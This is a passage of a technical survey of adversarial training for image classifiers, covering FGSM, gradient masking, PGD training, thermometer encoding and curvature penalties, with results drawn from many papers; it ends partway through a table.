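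With more than two classes, L1 weight decay is even more pessimistic because it treats each class score as if an attacker could perturb it separately, though a single perturbation usually can't align with every class's weight vector. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST from adversarial training of a maxout network with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but L1 weight decay on the first layer kept the training error above 5%, even with a coefficient of only 0.0025. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve its test error.

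Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) find a related penalty in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, which analyses two-layer ReLU networks as the perturbation budget shrinks to zero and the data and the number of units grow. They study an objective that closely resembles adversarial training, and prove that it selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances low complexity against a small average L1 norm of the input gradient. For a linear classifier, that norm is $\lVert w \rVert_1$. L1 penalties tend to push many entries to zero, which would explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks are concentrated on fewer pixels. Goodfellow's group had similarly noticed in 2014 that adversarial training made their network's weights more localized and easier to interpret.

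### Results on MNIST

Adversarial training reduced the test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. They also used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on ordinary validation images had levelled off and the adversarial error had not.

Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With it, four of five runs ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. This was the best result reported for models given no information about which pixels are neighbours. The previous best was 0.79%, a difference of less than one digit in the test set of 10,000.

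Robustness improved much more. The error rate under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

Training on random noise of the same size did not have this effect. A model trained with $\varepsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ had an error rate of 90.4%. The linear explanation predicts this, because random noise rarely makes an image harder to classify, while adversarial training picks out the rare perturbations that do.

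Goodfellow and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect deep networks to benefit from adversarial training. Unlike a linear classifier, a network with enough hidden units can approximate a function that is constant around each training image and still tells the classes apart. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function. But the 17.9% error rate comes from a one-step attack, the kind used in training, so it provides little evidence of how the network would perform against stronger attacks.

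### A recipe for ImageNet

Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to Inception v3 on ImageNet. They trained it on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps. Each machine processed batches of 32 images as follows:

1. Replace 16 of the 32 images with adversarial versions made against the current network. The attack takes one gradient step towards the class that the network considers least likely.
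2. Draw a separate $\varepsilon$ for each adversarial image, between 0 and 16 grey levels, with small values more likely than large ones. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the network became robust only to that value.
3. Update the weights using the loss
$$\frac{1}{(m-k) + \lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} J(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} J(x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\right),$$
with $m = 32$, $k = 16$ and $\lambda = 0.3$.

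These settings give the adversarial images 23% of the total weight, compared with 50% in the 2014 objective. Mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch was important because the network used batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from the batch.

The table shows accuracy with and without this training. The iterative results come from slightly earlier in training.

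| Attack | $\varepsilon$ in grey levels | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, least likely class | 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| One step, least likely class | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

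The network was nearly as accurate against one-step attacks as on unaltered images. But its accuracy against iterative attacks barely improved, and under the basic iterative method it did slightly worse than the undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, reduced accuracy on clean images and didn't make the networks robust. They suspected that the networks were too small.

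Making the network larger did help against one-step attacks. With two extra blocks of layers, the adversarially trained network was 78.1% accurate on clean images and 74.4% accurate under the one-step attack at $\varepsilon = 16$. Widening every layer also helped. At twice the normal width, the network was about as accurate under one-step attacks as on clean images.

On ImageNet, unlike on MNIST, adversarial training made the network slightly less accurate on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which helps when a model overfits a small dataset. ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their training images, so a regularizer could easily lower their accuracy.

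The failure against iterative attacks seemed less serious when the attacker had no access to the network, because iterative examples transferred poorly. Between two Inception v3 networks at $\varepsilon = 16$, 56% to 58% of successful FGSM examples transferred, compared with 13% to 15% for the iterative attack targeting the least likely class. The researchers concluded that robustness to one-step attacks gave indirect protection against black-box attackers.

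### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues used the least likely class because training on FGSM gave an absurd result, in which the attack apparently helped the network. The trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 87.0% of the images that FGSM had altered with $\varepsilon = 16$ and 88.7% of those altered with $\varepsilon = 8$.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. In logistic regression, for example, the perturbation is $-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ for one class and $+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ for the other, so the class can be identified from the perturbation alone. A deep network can learn to recognize such patterns if the attack produces them predictably. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more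 varied.

The remedy is to withhold the correct label from the attack. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing it with the network's own prediction. Training on this version of FGSM helped little. After 90,000 steps, accuracy under ordinary FGSM at $\varepsilon = 16$ was 40.0%, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training. Training on examples made by stepping towards the least likely class gave 72.2%, and using a random class instead gave 72.5%.

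The maxout network from 2014 had the same flaw. Kurakin and colleagues found that at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it leaked 79 labels on the 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused far more errors than that.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones even when the attack doesn't use the correct label. It suggests that after one-step training, the gradients at the clean and perturbed images can be slightly negatively correlated, so a step along the clean image's gradient may lower the loss. If so, the problem is broader than a leaked label, because the network's gradients have become misleading.

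### How one-step training hides the gradient

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this broader problem explained much of the success on ImageNet. A flexible network can minimize the loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the allowed size raises the loss much, or it can curve the loss sharply around each image, so that the gradient there no longer points towards harmful perturbations. The researchers compare the second case, called gradient masking, to reward hacking, in which an agent maximizes its formal objective in a way the designer didn't intend.

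A tiny ripple in the loss is enough. Suppose that changing a one-pixel image by $\delta$ gives a loss of

$$J(\delta) = 1 + \delta - 0.02\sin(100\,\delta).$$

Apart from a ripple of height 0.02, the loss rises steadily with $\delta$. But the slope at $\delta = 0$ is $1 - 2 = -1$, so FGSM moves the wrong way. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it reduces the loss from 1 to about 0.5, while a step in the opposite direction would raise it to about 1.5. At a random point, the slope has the right sign two-thirds of the time, so an attacker could do better by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

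Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It first changes each pixel value by $\alpha$ in a random direction, then uses the rest of the budget for a gradient step from the new point $x'$:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)), \qquad x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)).$$

On ImageNet, they used the version that steps towards the least likely class, with $\varepsilon = 16$ and $\alpha = 8$. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images under the plain one-step attack and 64.8% with the random start. An attack with two gradient steps produced an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient.

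Examples made for other networks also exposed the weakness. The defended Inception v3 misclassified 36.3% of the examples made for Inception v4, but only 26.6% of those made with its own gradients. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this reversal is a sign of gradient masking. Goodfellow's adversarially trained MNIST network had shown a smaller reversal, with an error rate of 19.6% on examples made for an undefended network and 17.9% on examples made for it directly. Kurakin and colleagues had hoped that adversarial training would protect against black-box attackers, but this protection was much weaker than it had seemed.

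Tramèr and colleagues measured how far the network had departed from linearity by comparing the one-step attack with a strong iterative attack on 1,000 images. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the undefended Inception v3 and 7% on the defended one. The average cosine similarity between the two perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not vanished, but it pointed in an unhelpful direction.

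These numbers bear on the linear explanation because, if the loss were linear throughout the perturbation budget, training against FGSM would be equivalent to training against every attack within that budget. This equivalence is exact for logistic regression. For the undefended Inception v3 at 16 grey levels, however, the linear approximation was poor, and adversarial training made it worse. An MNIST network with four fully connected hidden layers, which stayed close to linear, was less prone to gradient masking than convolutional networks.

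### Borrowing examples from other networks

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack uses the network's own gradients, so the network can weaken the attack by changing them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks that are already trained and whose weights stay fixed. Changing its own gradients doesn't help the network against these examples. In each batch, the adversarial examples come from either the current network or one of the fixed ones.

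The table shows error rates on ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 16$. The last column gives the worst result from 20 transfer attacks made with networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Clean images | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
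| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble-trained networks did best against adversarial examples transferred from other models, and the one-step attack on Inception v3 now produced 13% of the loss that the iterative attack produced. But an attacker with full access could still defeat these networks by using an iterative attack or starting from a random point, about as easily as they could defeat networks with ordinary adversarial training.

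*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organized at the 2017 NIPS conference to encourage new attacks and defences. The contest suited ensemble adversarial training because attacks were prepared without access to the defences. An Inception-ResNet v2 trained with this method finished first among 70 submissions in the first round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, and most of the top final entries built on it.

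The overall winner averaged 95.3% accuracy, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Another entry, which added random changes to each image before passing it to the released network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack.

### Training against many small steps

Mądry and colleagues dealt with gradient masking by using a stronger attack during training. They started from a precise statement of the goal:

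$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the most harmful perturbation for a given network. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that limit the damage from that perturbation. If the resulting loss is small for every image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. FGSM training solves the inner problem as if the loss were linear, while Mądry's group used PGD, which takes many small steps.

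Their training procedure finds a perturbation, holds it fixed and updates the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a drawback in this when they used FGSM. The sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't account for how the attack will change with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows that the gradient computed with the perturbation held fixed still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss if the perturbation is an exact maximizer and the loss is smooth. ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the loss on PGD examples still fell steadily during training.

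PGD can miss the worst perturbation too. But Mądry and colleagues found that runs from different starting points reached very similar losses, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

On MNIST they used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 they used $\varepsilon = 8$ grey levels and 7 steps of 2 levels each. The CIFAR-10 setting requires seven gradients to make each example and one more to update the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks.

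| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The PGD attack on MNIST took 100 steps and kept the best of 20 restarts, while the one on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps. In these tests, an attacker with full access to the network did better than one who relied on transfer, as one would expect if the gradients are informative. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, where the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 network's robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

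In the same study, networks trained on FGSM examples with a large $\varepsilon$ overfitted to the attack, lost accuracy on ordinary images and showed no robustness to PGD. With a small $\varepsilon$, FGSM was a reasonable training attack. Adding the random first step of Tramèr and colleagues wasn't enough to prevent the failure. An MNIST network trained on examples from their randomized attack classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with $\varepsilon = 8$ sometimes works and sometimes ends in what *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls catastrophic overfitting, a form of gradient masking.

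Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training also needs large networks. They started with a convolutional network for MNIST that had only two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower loss on PGD examples. The researchers explained that a simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but a robust classifier must separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, which can require a much more complicated boundary. This agrees with Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that their ImageNet networks were too small for iterative training.

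The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are fully black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes nearly all of a perturbation of 0.3. With this rounding step, an ordinary network without any adversarial training had an error of at most 11.4% under an iterative attack, about as good as Mądry's network.

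Both networks were also vulnerable to changes outside the perturbation budget. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20° and then applied the iterative attack, the accuracy of both networks fell to 65%, although rotation alone produced an error rate below 5%. Accuracy dropped below 50% when they also flipped five random pixels. Robustness to small changes in every pixel evidently didn't carry over to other changes that leave the digits easy for people to read.

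### Robust accuracy now

Many defences that seemed robust when published later failed under better attacks, so researchers now use standard tests. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also includes results from attacks tailored to particular defences. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, because new attacks can only lower it.

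The RobustBench leaderboard shows the progress of PGD training and methods derived from it on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$ grey levels. An ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Mądry's network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, slightly below the 45.8% originally reported. The current leader, a very large network from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It was trained using 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. Some published defences on the leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 1%.

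The runner-up shows why tailored attacks still matter. It adds an operation to an adversarially trained network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. Another attack, which approximates this operation when computing gradients, reduces the score to 73.10%.

ImageNet remains harder, even though its standard budget is only 4 grey levels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests two of the stronger models on ImageNet. Swin-L, a large vision transformer, has a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3%. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, reaches 78.8% and 60.1%. Networks of this kind now resist iterative attacks better than the 2016 network, whose accuracy fell to 7.5% at the same budget, though the attacks are not identical.

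How much clean accuracy robust models lose depends on which ordinary models they are compared with. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.94%, 13.06 points below the best. These gaps partly reflect differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same architecture, the average gap was 8.52 points. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, it was 7.92 points. These two averages include many older and weaker defences.

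## What happens when a network is made less linear or more linear

Researchers have tried making networks both less linear and more linear, and the results are mostly the opposite of what we would expect if networks were vulnerable because they are too linear. Highly nonlinear designs lost most or all of their apparent robustness under better attacks, while training that makes the loss more linear around each image can match the robustness from adversarial training.

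### RBF networks

The 2014 evidence for nonlinear models came from the RBF network. An RBF unit stores a point $\mu$ and outputs

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\big((x-\mu)^\top \beta\, (x-\mu)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a matrix that makes the exponent negative everywhere except at $\mu$. The output is 1 at $\mu$ and falls towards zero in every direction, whereas a linear score keeps growing with distance.

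Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to attack a shallow RBF network on MNIST. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. In the formula, if every pixel counts equally, the output drops from 60.6% to 1.2% when the distance from $\mu$ roughly triples. The researchers called such networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" in the sense that their confidence is low when they misclassify them. A system could therefore leave any image with a low confidence score unclassified.

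This was not a hard test, because FGSM lowers the probability of the correct class, which moves the image away from that class's stored point but not necessarily towards another's. An attacker who wanted a confident mistake would move the image towards another class's stored point, but the 2014 paper reports no such attack.

RBF units also generalize poorly, because any significant transformation of the image changes their output. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had a high error even on its training images. They hoped better optimization methods would make such models trainable.

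### Saturated networks

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) tried to make ordinary networks more nonlinear. They took the idea from neurons, whose branches can add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly before they start to behave like switches. Under the linear explanation, adversarial examples work because thousands of small contributions add up, and switch-like units might prevent that.

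They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes each unit's input $h$ toward values where the activation function is flat. For a ReLU, the penalty is proportional to $\max(0, h)$, which is zero when the unit is off. For a sigmoid, it is proportional to the slope $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$, which is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy on MNIST under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

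| Network | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks were trained without adversarial examples, and their accuracy on clean inputs remained between 95% and 99%. They also seemed to resist iterative attacks.

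A few weeks later, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, showed that the robustness probably came from rounding error. They trained their own saturated networks and found that over 98% of the sigmoid network's gradient entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM didn't change the image. On the remaining images, it succeeded 62% of the time.

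The zeros come from limited numerical precision. For an input of 20, a sigmoid's output is about 0.000000002 below 1. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this to exactly 1, so it computes a slope of zero. If the attacker divides the input by four, the output is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066, which the computer can represent. Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient on a copy of the network with its sigmoid inputs scaled down in this way, then tested the resulting images on the original network. The original's accuracy was 96.6% under plain FGSM and 1.7% under this attack. A similar correction reduced the accuracy of a saturated ReLU network from 98.0% to 8.4%.

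Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they couldn't be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. But their result shows that saturation alone doesn't make a network robust. A saturated network is like a staircase, flat in most places with sudden steps in between, and small changes to the input could still reach those steps.

Nayebi and Ganguli also observed that their saturated networks had a few very large weights among many small ones, and they report that such a distribution can protect even a linear classifier. This is probably because an L∞ attacker can shift a linear classifier's score by up to $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, which is smaller when the same L2 norm is concentrated in fewer weights. For example, the weight vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same L2 norm, but the attacker can shift the first score by $4\varepsilon$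 and the second by only $2\varepsilon$. Designers of spam filters had recommended the opposite, spreading the weights evenly, because a spammer changes a few words completely instead of every word a little.

### Thermometer encoding

The best-known attempt to break linearity came from Google, with Goodfellow among its authors. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, left the network almost unchanged but replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ of the code is

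$$\tau_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds. The network's first layer gives each entry its own weight, so a pixel's contribution can be any step function of its brightness, including one that rises and then falls. Without the encoding, the contribution would have to be proportional to the brightness.

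Small changes often have no effect on the code, so 0.66 and 0.69 share the same code. But raising 0.68 by 0.031, or eight grey levels, takes it past the threshold at 0.7 and flips an entry, just as a change of 0.1 would. If pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker limited to changes of 0.031 can flip an entry for nearly 30% of them by pushing each in a given direction. That is more than 800 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so many small changes can still add up.

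The code has no useful gradient, since its slope is zero everywhere except at the thresholds. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an iterative attack for it and trained networks against that attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, networks with the encoding alone were 50% accurate under attack. Seven-step adversarial training raised this to 80%, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training without the encoding.

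One of the reported results was a warning sign. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the accuracy to 67%, so an attacker without access to the network did better than one with full access. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, suspected gradient masking and designed an attack that avoids it. The attack runs the image through the real encoding but, when computing the gradient, replaces it with the smoother function

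$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

Rounding $\hat\tau_k$ up to a whole number gives the original code. (The paper prints this as rounding down, which must be a slip.) $\hat\tau_k$ has a slope of 1 wherever the pixel exceeds the threshold, so the attacker gets a gradient. The gradient is only approximate, but it is good enough over many steps.

Under this attack, the accuracy of the network with the encoding alone fell from 50% to 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for Mądry's network, so the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. They attribute the difference to the use of a weaker attack than theirs in training.

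Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same conference, including thermometer encoding. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

The shallow RBF network is the only nonlinear design here that no later attack has defeated, and it misclassified more than half of the altered digits even under FGSM. These results don't rule out a highly nonlinear network that is robust.

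### Penalizing curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) first examined how adversarial training changes the shape of the loss. They measured its curvature using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The Hessian's eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions and are all zero if the loss is linear. Because a ReLU network's logits have no curvature except at their kinks, the researchers estimated the Hessian from gradients at points a short distance apart, which picks up the kinks in between.

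Some extra training on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of a CIFAR-10 network and left simple attacks nearly as effective as strong ones. With perturbations of up to 4 grey levels, the original network was 38.0% accurate under FGSM and 0.2% accurate under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it was 61.0% accurate under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

The lower curvature could have been a side effect of the training and not the cause of the robustness. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial examples. Their penalty is

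$$\lVert \nabla_x J(x + hz) - \nabla_x J(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $z$ is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction and $h$ is a short distance. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same along this step, as it would on a linear loss. They chose the FGSM direction because the loss tends to curve strongly there. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 grey levels.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, PGD |
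|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The robustness seems real. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients was weaker than PGD. The penalty therefore reproduces most of the benefit of adversarial training, but a substantial gap of seven points remains on the smaller network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have effects beyond curvature, or that they may not have found the best settings.

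They say their result contradicts the 2014 view because making a network more robust requires decreasing its curvature, not increasing it.

### Penalizing the error of the linear approximation

Curvature at one point doesn't guarantee that the loss is nearly linear throughout the budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within it:

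$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big| J(x+\eta) - J(x) - \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x) \big|.$$

For every allowed perturbation, the triangle inequality then gives

$$|J(x+\eta) - J(x)| \le |\eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x).$$

The first term on the right depends on how steep the loss is, and the second depends on how far the loss departs from a straight line. If both are small, no allowed perturbation can raise the loss much.

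Qin and colleagues penalize both terms. They search for the perturbation $\eta^*$ at which the linear approximation is worst, then minimize

$$J(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,|\eta^* \cdot \nabla_x J(x)|.$$

The search still takes gradient steps, but fewer than adversarial training. The table compares large CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8 grey levels. TRADES is a training method that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. The last column gives the accuracy under an attack that tries every wrong class in turn.

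| Training | Clean | Standard strong attack | Every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Curvature penalty | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training gave slightly higher accuracy under the weaker attack but lost more accuracy under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues suspect that it leaves some gradient masking, while a simple attack can find most of the weaknesses of a network whose loss is nearly linear.

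The advantage was larger on ImageNet. With a budget of 4 grey levels, networks trained with the penalty were 47.0% accurate under attack and 72.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. Training with the penalty used two gradient steps per search instead of 30 and took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The tests cover only 1,000 images, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. At 16 grey levels, accuracy under attack was below 8% for every method, and parts of other objects became visible in the altered pictures.

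*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a whole network's curvature from its layers and penalizes that limit. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) instead changes the activation functions and finds that smoother ones largely prevent robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robust accuracy late in adversarial training.

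### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training accidentally makes networks less linear. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples and varied only the number of steps. With one or two steps, the error of the linear approximation was around 10, and the accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0%. With four steps, the error was around 0.1 and the accuracy was 45.91%. Using 16 steps raised the accuracy only to 46.14%.

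Catastrophic overfitting can happen suddenly in the middle of training. The network gets even better at resisting FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data).

The failure matters because one-step training takes much less computation than multi-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter made one-step training popular again in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020). According to *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, they showed that starting FGSM from a random point within the budget can prevent the collapse.

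Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. One gradient step then no longer finds harmful perturbations to train on. Their remedy is a gradient-alignment penalty,

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x J(x),\; \nabla_x J(x+\eta)\big),$$

averaged over random perturbations $\eta$ within the budget. On a linear loss it is zero, because the gradient is the same everywhere. For the earlier one-pixel loss with a small ripple, the gradient at a random point has the opposite sign from the gradient at the image two-thirds of the time, so the average penalty is 4/3. This penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so it doesn't directly make the loss less steep. The adversarial examples still have to do that.

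*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) prevents the collapse with a penalty based on the error of the linear approximation, much like the penalty Qin and colleagues used.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse in finer detail by retraining a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saving its weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. At a finer resolution, this similarity began to decline 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, which fits the view that the loss of linearity comes first. After the collapse, even a three-step attack was a misleading test of robustness, since the network's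 accuracy under it was 86%.

Pan also explains why training doesn't restore the lost robustness. A running average of the weights stayed robust during the collapse, so Pan tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along that line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

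Pan resets the weights to their average whenever robustness on validation images drops. Combined with penalties on the difference between the logits for clean and adversarial images, the resets prevented the collapse in every run, and the network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Without the resets, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, even though the training attack started from a random point. Resetting did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

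Other recent papers look at what the network learns when it collapses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. This resembles label leaking, where the perturbation reveals the correct label. Both accounts are compatible with the network becoming less linear, since linearity describes the shape of the loss function, not what the network has learned.

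### Steep and curved are different things

The apparent contradiction with the 2014 paper arises because a function can be linear without being steep. A constant function, for example, is perfectly linear, but perturbing its input never changes its output. The 2014 calculation gives a large shift because the slope is large, as measured by $\lVert w \rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values.

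A theorem by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues separates the two effects. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, $g$ the L2 norm of the gradient, and $\nu$ the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the smallest perturbation that changes the label has an L2 norm of at least

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right).$$

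This is the exact distance if the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. As $\nu$ approaches zero, the distance approaches $c/g$, the result for a linear loss. The table gives the distance for $c = 1$.

| Gradient $g$ | Curvature $\nu$ | Distance to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
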